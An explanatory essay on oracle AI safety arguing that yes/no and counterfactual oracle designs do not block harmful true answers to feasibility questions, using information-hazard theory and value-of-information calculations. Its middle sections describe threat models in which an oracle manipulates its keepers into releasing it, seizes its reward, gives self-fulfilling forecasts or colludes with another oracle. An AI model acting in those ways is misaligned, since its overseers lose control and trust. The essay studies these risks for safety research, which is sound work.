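# Why limiting an AI oracle to yes or no does not make questions about feasibility safe

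## What is a feasibility question, and why might a bare "yes" be dangerous?

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that is only permitted to answer questions. People type a question, read the reply and decide what to do about it, and the system has no other channel to the outside world. The encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines at length how people might control such a system.

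The proposal responds to the worry that an AI far better than people at reaching its goals, and free to act, could do enormous damage if those goals were flawed. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) gives several reasons for preferring an oracle. An AI that can only send text has far fewer ways of escaping human control than one with access to factories. A safe oracle is also easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an AI that acts in the world, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Its keepers can also add further checks once it is in the box.

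Armstrong concludes only that oracles are safer than the alternative, not that they are safe. An oracle might still talk its keepers into releasing it. Researchers have since designed restricted oracles with that problem in mind, including one kind limited to very short answers and another that answers as if nobody will read the reply. But a truthful answer to a certain kind of question can be dangerous even if the oracle never tries to manipulate anyone.

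### Four ways to ask whether something is possible

A feasibility question is a question whose answer tells the reader whether anyone can achieve some capability, perhaps with stated means or by a stated date. Let process X stand for an industrial process that nobody has yet carried out and that would have both protective and destructive uses. People can ask about it in at least four ways:

- **In principle.** Can anyone carry out process X at all? A yes means that no law of nature stands in the way. It leaves open whether the work would take a century or the budget of a large state.
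- **With given means.** Can ten people with ordinary laboratory equipment carry out process X? A yes tells small groups that X is within their reach.
- **By a given date.** Can anyone carry out process X before 2030? A yes tells the reader how soon to expect company.
- **By a given method.** Does method M achieve process X? A yes tells the reader what to try.

A yes reveals more when the question is specific. If ten people with ordinary equipment can do X, then X is possible in principle, but many things that break no law of nature are still beyond anyone's ability. A no reveals more when the question is general, because "impossible in principle" rules out every method, while "method M does not work" rules out only M.

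Feasibility questions that include a date can be ambiguous. "Can anyone do X before 2030?" is about ability, while "Will anyone do X before 2030?" is also about whether anyone will try. A yes to the second question reveals that a competitor exists as well as that X is possible, and a no might mean only that nobody will try. Questions about methods also let a patient asker search for one that works. If exactly one of eight candidate methods works, three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each can rule out half of the remaining methods.

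Questions of this sort already appear in the oracle literature as examples of good use. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is a question about a given method, and which of several research projects, in fields such as machine learning, biotech and economics, is most likely to succeed. To reward the oracle for a good answer to the second question, they suggest funding the project it picks alongside a random one from the list, then comparing the two. The second question is close to a feasibility question but not quite one, because the best project on a list may still be unlikely to succeed. An honest user, meaning anyone who wants the answer for protection or benign use, has excellent reasons to ask such questions.

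### True information that does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the standard definition of an information hazard: a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, though they do harm too. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that a hazard is a risk, not a certain harm. A fact can be hazardous even if nobody ever misuses it, and even if publishing it does more good than harm. It often endangers people other than those who learn it.

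Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information is transferred, and three of them matter here. A *data hazard* comes from detailed specifics, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, which a single yes-or-no answer cannot convey. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will set out to replicate it and succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at a potent possibility, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of options, most of them useless, so any hint about where to look helps a great deal.

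A bare yes to "is process X possible?" barely counts as an idea hazard. A developer learns roughly what to build from the fission example, but learns from the yes only that the effort could succeed. The explainer's author, replying to a reader's comment, classes demonstrations as idea hazards because showing that you have done something conveys one true idea, that it is doable, and no data on how to do it.

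Attention hazards arise even before the oracle has answered. If word gets out that a government chose to ask its oracle about process X, a rival, meaning anyone who learns the answer and could use the capability to do harm, has a reason to look at X. Keeping quiet is also risky, since Bostrom also observes that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

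Bostrom's paper also sorts hazards by their effects, and the relevant one here is the *enemy hazard*, the risk that an enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. His main example is military research. A country that investigates new weapons produces knowledge that its enemies may later steal, observe or guess, so its own research can endanger it. An oracle would make such knowledge much easier to produce, because one question would establish a fact that once took a research programme.

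### Wiener on the atomic bomb

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already made a bolder version of the point about demonstrations in the early 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he compared science to codebreaking. The most important thing a codebreaker can know, he wrote, is that the message is not gibberish, which is why people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless messages in with the real ones. He thought the same was true of nature's secrets, and that the most informative single fact anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. In his view, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it.

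Wiener concluded from this that the one secret the United States might have kept about the bomb was that it could be built, and that the country had given this away "without the least inhibition". He thought scientific talent and laboratories were so widely distributed that others would now build a bomb more or less independently in a few years.

Wiener offers no data for the fifty per cent figure and does not explain whether it means half the years of work, half the money or half the odds of success. The chapter does describe an episode from his own experience, in which at least three wartime military projects, sealed off from one another by secrecy, ran into the same type of integral equation. Each had to solve it afresh, which took six months to a year and probably more. The episode is decent evidence that secrecy wastes effort and that able people with the same need arrive at the same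 result. It is not evidence about the value of knowing that an answer exists, because secrecy kept each project from learning what the others had found. The fifty per cent claim also suited Wiener's case against military secrecy, since guarding the remaining secrets does little good if the main one is already out.

His remark combines two effects. A person who knows that an answer exists is more likely to start looking for it and less likely to give up at a dead end. The bomb also showed that a state could build such a weapon within a few years with the industry of the 1940s, which settled the questions about means and date as well as the question of principle. A yes that covered only whether process X is possible in principle would be less useful.

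### The argument

Put next to the work on oracles, these remarks yield an argument with four premises:

1. The two restricted designs limit how much information an oracle's answer contains, or what the oracle can gain by giving it.
2. They do not limit which facts the answer contains.
3. Some dangerous facts fit into one bit, the amount of information in a choice between yes and no. "Process X is feasible" may be such a fact.
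4. A rival who learns such a fact may act on it, and might not have acted otherwise.

It follows that an oracle can obey either restriction perfectly, answer truthfully, and still help somebody do harm.

No author appears to have made this whole argument about oracles. It combines ideas from Bostrom, Wiener and the oracle literature, which comes close to making it several times. Armstrong briefly acknowledges, citing Bostrom, that an oracle's answers "might in themselves be dangerous", then turns to the danger from the oracle itself. When the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions in a thread titled *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one reader asked whether "safe" meant that people could do nothing stupid with the answer or that the oracle would not consume the universe to compute it. Another included what people do with the answers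 in a list of six things that determine whether the whole arrangement is safe. Most of the replies, though, discuss the oracle's conduct, such as how to cap its energy use or catch it lying.

Premise 1 only describes the designs. Premise 2 follows from what Armstrong considers an advantage of oracles. If people with opposed values can agree on what a safe oracle is, then a safe oracle answers all of them accurately. As he puts it, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to building one. That makes the engineering easier, but it also means the specification doesn't distinguish a rival's question from an honest user's.

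At least one other proposal does restrict the questions. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy proposes a protocol for confining a superintelligent AI that allows people to ask it only "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help and whose possible answers are equally likely. His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The AI indicates which to try first, and a panel of experts can check beforehand that the question is safe.

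This would block some feasibility questions. If nearly everyone expects process X to fail, the two answers are not equally likely and the question does not qualify. But if informed opinion is evenly split and a few years of ordinary research would settle the matter, "is process X feasible?" qualifies. Yampolskiy calls such a question safe because the answer only speeds up what people would have found out anyway. Speeding up a cancer cure is purely beneficial, but a few years' head start on a weapon may be all that the rival wanted.

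Premise 3 needs little defence, but a yes is useful only to a reader who knows the question. The question describes process X, and the yes adds the last piece of information, that X is feasible.

Premise 4, a claim about how people behave, is the most doubtful. Bostrom writes only that demonstrations "sometimes" have this effect, and he declines to estimate how common or serious information hazards are. Wiener is much more confident but gives no evidence. A yes changes what a rival does only if the rival has the skill and money to pursue process X, has held back because success looked doubtful, and believes the answer. A rival who was already convinced would have started anyway, and one without a laboratory can do little with the news.

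An oracle's answer differs from the cases that Bostrom and Wiener had in mind because people have to take it on trust. A working bomb convinces even people who distrust its builders, whereas an oracle's yes convinces only those who trust both the oracle and whoever passed the answer on. In another respect the oracle's yes is worse. By the time the world learned that an atomic bomb was possible, the Americans already had one, which gave them a lead over anyone who tried to copy them. An oracle can answer before anyone has built anything, and then the honest user who asked has no lead over a rival who overheard.

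## What do the yes/no and counterfactual designs protect against?

Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* proposes two restricted designs to guard against an oracle choosing an answer for its effect on the people who read it. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short fixed list of answers, in the extreme case yes or no. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

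### An oracle that answers for its own ends

If developers train an oracle with a reward, a number that is higher for better answers, a capable oracle will give whichever answer has the highest expected reward. Usually that is the accurate one. But some message might persuade readers to release the oracle, which could then seize control of the reward and get far more of it than accurate answers would bring. Armstrong and O'Rorke make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle may be much cleverer than its users and will send such a message if doing so increases its expected reward. Armstrong's forum announcement, *Oracle paper*, describes the problem in cryptographers' terms. Alice needs answers from her oracle, and the oracle must not pass key information to an eavesdropper called Eve.

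An oracle can also steer events without escaping. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices as predicted. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives, and it may favour whichever makes the world easier to predict. They point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. Self-fulfilling answers are the wrong kind for warnings because, as Holtman (2021) observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

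### Short answers from a fixed list

Let K be the shortest dangerous message, for instance the shortest text that could talk a reader into releasing the oracle. The user draws up a list L of permitted answers, each shorter than K. The oracle can pick only from L, so it cannot send K. A choice from a list of 1,024 answers carries ten bits of information, and a choice between yes and no carries one. Nobody knows how long K is, which is a good reason to allow only yes or no, since a persuasive plea for release will not fit into one bit.

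A dangerous message might still fit into several hundred yes-or-no answers. The design therefore runs the oracle for a single episode and rewards it only for that episode's answer, so it has no reason to use one answer to prepare for the next. Adding a second oracle brings the problem back. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider asking one oracle for the first five bits of a ten-bit answer and another for the remaining five. If people cannot check the first half on its own, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when the whole message frees them. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts, each of which people can verify before they ask the next.

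The list limits manipulation but doesn't remove the motive for it. People read the answer and act on it before they reward the oracle, so the oracle does best by choosing the item whose consequences bring it the most reward. A reader made this point under *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Suppose an unfriendly AI is about to emerge, and people ask the oracle which of several actions to take, one of which would stop that AI. The oracle would recommend a different action, because the victorious AI could then give it the maximum reward.

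### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

The counterfactual oracle removes the motive itself. It works in four steps:

1. The user asks a question, and the oracle places its answer in sealed storage.
2. A random device decides, with a small probability, whether to trigger an erasure event, in which people never see the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
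4. If there is an erasure, the episode continues until the true outcome is known. An automatic system then compares the stored answer with the outcome and pays the reward.

In symbols, the oracle's reward is R′ = I_E × R. Here R is an ordinary reward for accuracy, E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. Writing 𝔼 for expected value,

𝔼(R′) = P(E) × 𝔼(R | E).

The oracle's answer cannot change P(E), which depends only on the random device. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by doing better when E happens, and in those cases no one reads its answer, so the answer cannot influence anyone.

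The oracle's answer then depends on how R measures accuracy. Let F be the quantity it is asked about, let a be its answer, and let R = −(a − F)², so that the penalty is the squared error. Given an erasure, the average penalty is the variance of F plus (a − 𝔼(F | E))². The oracle's answer doesn't affect the variance, so its best answer is a = 𝔼(F | E), its honest expectation of F if nobody reads the answer.

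The squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, a rule under which the oracle does best by reporting what it believes. Suppose the oracle believes the chance of a yes is 60%. Under the squared-error rule, its average penalty is 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%, so it reports 60%. If the penalty were the plain error instead, those averages would be 0.48 and 0.40, so the oracle would exaggerate.

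Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the design in machine-learning terms. An erasure turns the current question into a training example, and people or instruments produce the correct label without influence from the oracle. The random device acts only after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot tell a training question from a real one and has to treat them alike. Learning is slow, because if erasures occur on one question in a hundred, the oracle learns nothing from the other ninety-nine. Holtman's version avoids real erasures by having the oracle plan for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen, but its learning system must then predict a situation that never occurs in its data.

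Other oracles can undo the protection. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but takes into account that people will see the other oracle's. Together, the two can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

Even a single oracle's answer can be wrong about the world that its readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rorke simulate an oracle that forecasts the profits of 26 companies, where people change the profits by reacting to the forecasts. A forecast of 6 leads to an actual profit of 7.8, or 30% more. Such a gap doesn't lower a counterfactual oracle's score, because the system never scores a forecast that people have read. In *Contest*, Armstrong concedes that the counterfactual oracle's answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

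### Why a true yes gets past both designs

The low-bandwidth design limits the length of a message to limit what the oracle could do with it. Length is a sensible measure of how much room there is for persuasion, but a poor measure of how dangerous a fact is, because the question can supply nearly all the content. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed that a low-bandwidth oracle should find the most serious bug in a piece of software by choosing from a list of code locations and bug types. The entrant noted that the answer could be used for cyber-attack as well as defence. The answer would be very short, and an attacker could use it without any manipulation by the oracle.

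If the user redefined K to cover dangerous truths as well, and "process X is feasible" were one of them, the shortest dangerous message would be the single word "yes". The user would then have to remove "yes" from the permitted answers, and an oracle that can only answer "no" gives no information.

The counterfactual design fails to stop the same yes for a different reason. Whether process X is possible doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the oracle's answer, so P(X is feasible | E) = P(X is feasible), where E is the event that the answer is erased unread. The oracle answers as if nobody will read it, but its answer is equally correct if someone does. On feasibility questions, a counterfactual oracle therefore gives the same answer as an unrestricted honest oracle, and if one answer in a hundred is erased, people read the other ninety-nine. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued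 Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proves a matching result for oracles that report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When the answer doesn't influence the outcome, the set reduces to the ordinary estimate.

An oracle with good intentions would not solve the problem either. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that tries to help a defender against an attacker but cannot tell them apart, so both receive the same advice. Their main theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player gains what the other loses. If the advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy, an attacker who can compute at least as much as she can will be able to use the same advice to compute his.

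They also give a simpler example, about information rather than computation. A treasure is in one of two places, and two players each choose one place to search, sharing the treasure if both choose correctly. Without advice, each player gets half of it on average. If only the defender learns where it is, her average share rises to three quarters. If both learn, each gets half on average, so the defender gains nothing from the advice.

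An honest user may gain from process X without making anyone worse off, so feasibility questions are not zero-sum, and the theorem doesn't prove that a public yes must help a rival as much as an honest user. Mattsson and colleagues even construct a game in which public advice helps only the defender. It has four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. If the AI announces which situation has occurred when it is one of the defender's two, but doesn't reveal which of the attacker's two has occurred, the defender's average payoff rises from a half to three quarters. If it announces everything, her payoff stays at a half. The gain comes from choosing which facts to publish, which neither the low-bandwidth design nor the counterfactual design does.

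### Forecasts of what people will do

Readers can, however, change the answer to "Will anyone carry out process X before 2030?" Suppose the chance is 30% if nobody reads the oracle's answer, because two laboratories are already working on it. Most outsiders had thought the chance was about 5%. After they read 30%, some of them start working on it too, and the real chance rises to 45%. The counterfactual oracle still reports 30%, because it leaves out the effect of people reading its answer.

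An honest user who plans protective measures around that figure will prepare too little. The rival can adjust the figure because he knows whether he intends to start. The figure could also turn out too high, if governments read 30% and ban the work, which lowers the true chance. Holtman hopes for this kind of warning, so an answer that becomes false because people read it is not always bad.

Heitzig objects to counterfactual answers because whoever asks a question already knows that they will read the reply. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, he writes, the answer "describes the wrong world". He proposes instead an oracle that takes its readers into account. This again allows several self-fulfilling answers, so the oracle reports a set of answers chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the set is an interval from the estimate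 if readers get no information to a self-fulfilling one. An answer of "30% to 45%" would disclose more about the effect of publication, but rivals would also learn from it that others are likely to join them.

### Somebody has to try process X

Under the counterfactual design, a user who asks whether process X can be carried out must also commit, before seeing any answer, to attempting it whenever an erasure occurs. After an erasure, the automatic system rewards the oracle by comparing its stored answer with the true outcome. Unlike next month's share prices, the outcome of process X will not be known unless somebody tries it.

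Armstrong accepts this kind of commitment for choosing research teams. The user promises to fund randomly chosen teams for a year if the answer is erased. One contest entrant, who wanted to ask what would follow from some action X, gave the general rule that the user should "actually do X" if the answer is erased.

The expense may be bearable. If an attempt costs 100 and erasures affect one question in a hundred, the commitment adds 1 to the average cost of a question. The problem is the attempt itself. A health agency that wants to know whether ten people with ordinary laboratory equipment could carry out process X must be ready to give ten people that equipment and have them try. If they succeed, the agency will have created the capability it was worried about.

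An attempt also tests a narrower question than the one the user had in mind. If a team fails after a year, it has shown only that this team could not carry out process X in a year, and the process may still be feasible. The oracle predicts the outcome that the scoring system will record, so its answer reflects the chance that the promised attempt would succeed. A yes therefore implies that the process is feasible with that team's means and by its deadline, as well as in principle, while a no doesn't rule out success by other means or at a later date.

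The commitment has to be genuine because the oracle predicts what people will do after an erasure. If it expects them to drop the question, and the system scores a missing result as a no, then its best answer is no, however feasible process X may be. Users must also resist asking again after an erasure. Armstrong, in replies under *Oracle paper*, would rather make erasures rarer than allow repeated questions. Asking again is a problem here because the team may give up if it reads a second answer of no halfway through the attempt, and the oracle's answer would then have influenced the result that the system uses to score it.

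The guarantee that Wei Dai describes depends on every question having some chance of becoming a training example. It would therefore not cover dangerous questions if they were exempted from erasure and the oracle were trained on harmless ones, such as whether some new glue will hold. The oracle might still generalise correctly to the exempt questions, but if it can recognise them, it could treat them differently.

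The oracle could instead predict the verdict of a panel of experts who would study process X on paper for a year after an erasure. In the entries that Armstrong liked best in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, a counterfactual oracle similarly reports what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Using a panel avoids building anything dangerous, but the answer is only as good as the experts, and a rival who reads it still gets the result of a year's expert work without doing it.

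When a low-bandwidth oracle says something is feasible, people tend to try it, which tests the answer. When it says no, they usually don't try. Unless people sometimes attempt what the oracle has called impossible, they will never catch its false noes.

### What the designers claimed

Armstrong and O'Rorke set out to show that their oracles would not manipulate people into releasing them and would still have a reason to answer helpfully. A truthful yes about process X is consistent with both claims, so the argument about feasibility does not refute them. But they go further in their conclusion and call the designs "both safe and useful", which Wei Dai criticised as wrong or misleading. His list of remaining dangers includes a hostile AI or government taking over the reward signal, and a training process producing an oracle with unintended goals. These are ways for the oracle's answers to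 go wrong, and his list does not include the danger of people misusing a correct answer.

Armstrong's contest set a broader standard. It defined good questions as ones that get information out of an oracle "without increasing risk". This would exclude a dangerous feasibility question, but only if the person asking recognised the danger.

The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The paper's safety argument covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, and explicitly leaves deliberate misuse of an honest predictor "out of scope". The system around the predictor includes a separate guardrail, which estimates how much more harm releasing an answer would cause than staying silent, and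 withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Unlike the limits on length and reward, this check considers the effects of people having a true answer.

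## How can one bit be worth so much?

A yes or no answer can be worth a lot to a rival because he cares about what the answer lets him do, whereas bits measure how surprising it is.

### What a bit measures

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured the information in a message by how improbable it was. If a reader gives an answer a probability p before hearing it, the answer carries −log₂ p bits, which is its *surprisal*. An answer with a probability of one half carries one bit, and an answer with a probability of one quarter carries two. The average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, is the *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability of a yes, the entropy is

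H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. A particular answer can carry much more. Suppose a reader thinks process X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being feasible. A yes would carry about 10 bits and a no about 0.0014 bits. Since the answer will almost certainly be no, the average is only 0.011 bits.

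The average is therefore a poor guide to which questions are safe. If an oracle's keepers allowed each user twelve bits of average information, a user could ask twelve questions with even odds of a yes, or a thousand questions that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a yes. The thousand questions would produce one yes on average, and hardly anyone would have expected it.

Researchers who study leaks of secret data have run into the same difficulty. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that Shannon's average suits a channel that people use repeatedly, but not a leak in which an adversary sees only one or a few outputs.

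Ronald Howard, who taught engineering at Stanford, made a more basic complaint in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). If you are as likely to lose everything on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same number of bits. A theory based only on the probabilities of events, and not their consequences, cannot describe how much uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

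### What the question contributes

The low-bandwidth design doesn't limit the length of questions. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations, and someone asks the oracle whether 482916 opens it. The chance of a yes is one in a million, so a yes would carry about 20 bits of information, enough to pick one combination out of a million. The six digits were only the user's guess, and the user would learn from a yes that they open the safe.

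The question "Can anyone make X by method Y?" works the same way. The description of method Y may run to fifty pages of materials, temperatures and timings, and a single yes confirms all of it. An oracle can therefore confirm a weapon blueprint that the user already has. This mostly helps people who are already close to succeeding. A novice who makes up fifty pages of instructions will get a no and learn very little from it.

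In *The NP genie*, Aaronson (2018) imagines restricted versions of the all-knowing genie in folk tales. He notes that storytellers sometimes limit the length of the question to prevent anyone from packing every imaginable question into one. One of his genies is an oracle that answers only whether a given computer program will ever halt, and he wonders which program would be most useful to ask about. The reply's usefulness comes entirely from the choice of program. For example, if the program searches the even numbers above two and halts only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, the reply settles Goldbach's conjecture.

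Aaronson's genie can reply with up to 1,000 characters. He remarks that a genie who only called out "hotter" or "colder" while people searched would be more or less as helpful, because each hint narrows the search. Fewer than 5,000 yes-or-no answers can spell out any 1,000-character text written with 26 letters and a space. A user can still ask 5,000 questions even if the oracle runs for only one episode at a time.

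A yes can reveal that process X is feasible even if the question doesn't mention X. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) repeats an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Anyone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Similarly, if process X is the only way to make some alloy cheaply, a yes to "Will this alloy be cheap by 2035?" reveals to anyone who knows this that X is feasible.

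### What an answer is worth to a rival

Howard proposed measuring what information is worth by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before a decision. The *value of information* is the expected result with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected result without it.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If the clairvoyant reveals the company's costs, the expected profit rises to 28/96. If he reveals the lowest competing bid instead, it rises to 54/96. The second fact is worth 27 times as much as the first, although it takes only one more bit to write down to the same precision, because its range is twice as wide. Howard explains the difference by what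 the company can do with each fact. Once it knows the competing bid, it can be sure of winning the contract by bidding just below it, or it can stay out if the price is too low.

The same method works for feasibility questions. Suppose everyone initially gives process X a 5% chance of being feasible. This is their *prior*, and their probability after hearing the answer is their *posterior*. If they trust the oracle, the posterior is 100% after a yes and 0% after a no.

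A rival can attempt process X for 100. If the process is feasible, the attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding, and success is worth 1,000 to him. If the process is not feasible, he loses his 100. When the probability of feasibility is p, an attempt is worth on average

0.8 × 1,000 × p − 100 = 800p − 100.

This is positive when p is above 12.5%, which is the rival's *action threshold*. At 5%, an attempt would lose 60 on average, so he does not try. After a yes, an attempt is worth 700. Before the oracle answers, he has a 5% chance of hearing a yes, so access to the answer is worth 5% of 700, or 35, which is the most he should pay for it in advance. If he overhears a yes that someone else paid for, he gets the whole 700.

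An honest user can pay 20 for preparations that bring in 200 if process X is feasible. Her action threshold is 10%, so she too does nothing at 5%. After a yes, her preparations would gain her 180, so with a 5% chance of a yes, access to the answer is worth 9 to her. The rival would outbid her for it, though other figures could reverse this.

Everyone else cares about the chance that the rival succeeds. The oracle raises that chance from zero, because he never tries without it, to 4% (5% × 80%). The table below gives the same quantities for rivals with other priors.

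| Rival's prior | Average information in the answer | Value of the answer to the rival | Chance that he succeeds without the answer | Chance that he succeeds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.7 | 0% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 35 | 0% | 4% |
| 12% | 0.53 bits | 84 | 0% | 9.6% |
| 15% | 0.61 bits | 85 | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 72% | 72% |

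The average information is greatest at 50%, but the value to the rival is greatest near his action threshold. A rival below the threshold gains from hearing yes, because he then makes an attempt he would otherwise have skipped. A rival above the threshold would have tried anyway, so he gains from hearing no, which saves him 100. The answer is worth almost the same amount to him at 12% and at 15%, but it makes him more dangerous only at 12%. To work this out, the oracle's keepers would need to know not only the question but also what the rival believes and what an attempt would cost him.

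Howard also found that facts can be worth more together than separately. In the bidding example, knowing the company's costs is worth 1/96 and knowing the competing bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. The effect can be much larger with feasibility questions. Suppose there are ten possible methods for process X, only one of which could work, and the rival can afford a single attempt. If he learns only that the process is feasible, he has to pick a method at random, and his chance of success is 8%. The attempt is then worth 80 on average and costs 100, so he does not try. If he learns only which method would work if any did, the probability that the process is feasible is still 5%, so again he does not try. Each answer alone is worth nothing to him, but together they are worth 35. Keepers who approved answers one at a time could therefore find both harmless.

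All these figures depend on the rival trusting the answer. Howard treats the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what any real source is worth, and an answer that leaves some doubt is worth less. The figures also assume that the rival cares only about averages. A more cautious rival would want better odds before risking his 100, so his threshold would be higher and he would wait for a yes across a wider range of priors. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that economists have valued information for people who mind risk either by the rise in expected utility or by the highest price they should pay. The two methods give the same result for the rival in the standing example.

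### When to give up

In the running example, the rival makes one attempt and quickly learns whether it worked. Real research can go on for years without success, and a team that has found nothing does not know whether it is close or looking for something that does not exist.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyse this kind of search in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their examples are health authorities trying out a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. In their model, named after slot machines, a player divides her time between a safe arm, which pays a known amount, and a risky arm, which pays out at random moments if it is good and never if it is bad. Each day on the risky arm without a payout makes her a little more pessimistic, but a single payout proves that the arm is good.

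Let p be the probability that the risky arm is good, and let λ be the rate at which a good arm pays out. As long as nothing happens, Bayes' rule gives

dp/dt = −λ p (1 − p).

Equivalently, the odds against a good arm, (1 − p)/p, grow by a factor of e^(λt) in t years.

Now suppose a team starts out with a prior of 50% for process X. If the process is feasible, success comes at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. The search costs 40 a year, and success brings a single prize of 1,000. When the probability of feasibility is p, the search earns 0.2 × 1,000 × p, or 200p, a year on average. This covers the cost as long as p is above 20%. The odds against feasibility are 1 to 1 at the start and 4 to 1 when p reaches 20%, so a team without success gives up after

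ln(4) / 0.2 ≈ 6.9 years.

In Keller and colleagues' own model, a good arm keeps producing rewards after the first success, so it is worth searching somewhat past the point where the search stops covering its costs. A single prize gives no such reason to continue.

If process X is feasible, a team has a one in four chance of finding nothing in 6.9 years, so a quarter of the teams with a feasible project abandon it. A team that has heard a yes never gives up, because another year of search earns 200 on average and costs 40, no matter how many years have already passed without success.

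The team's chance of success is 37.5% without the answer and 50% with it. Without the answer, the team expects to win 375 in prize money and spend about 214, for a net gain of about 161. With the answer, it searches only if the process is feasible, and then spends 200 on average to win 1,000. The process is feasible half the time, so the expected gain is 400. The answer, which carries exactly one bit at a prior of 50%, is therefore worth about 239 to the team.

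In this model, a yes does not speed up the three quarters of teams that would have succeeded before giving up. The other quarter now continue, and they need another five years on average. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to it. He may have been right about real research, since a team that is sure of success can raise more money and hire more people, whereas the model gives every team the same fixed effort. A yes can also start a search, because a team with a prior below 20% would never have begun without it.

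Doubt also slows groups of teams that can see one another's results, as in Keller and colleagues' model, because each failure discourages all of them. If two teams like the one above both search at full effort, they reach 20% in half the time. Each team also has a reason to hold back and let the others do the searching. When all the teams follow the same strategy, this holds them back so much that they do the same total amount of search before giving up, however many teams there are. Once an oracle has publicly answered yes, no team has to wait for another to succeed or takes another's failure as a bad sign.

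### Several rivals

In Keller and colleagues' model, one team's success takes nothing away from the others. If there is only one prize, each team also has to consider what its rivals will do with the answer. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends Howard's theory to such cases, where learning a fact about nature may also change how competitors behave.

Suppose three rivals in the standing example hear the yes, but only one can collect the 1,000. If more than one succeeds, each successful rival has an equal chance of getting it. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Each rival can expect a third of 992, or about 331, which leaves 231 after paying for the attempt, instead of 700. Up to nine rivals can make an attempt and still expect a profit, though with nine it is only 11 each. With ten, each would expect a small loss.

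As more rivals hear the answer, it becomes worth less to each of them, but the danger to everyone else grows. It grows only a little here, because a single rival already has an 80% chance of success, and much faster when the rivals are less skilled. Suppose an attempt costs only 10 but has only a 10% chance of success after a yes. At the 5% prior, such a rival still would not try. If ten of them try after a yes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

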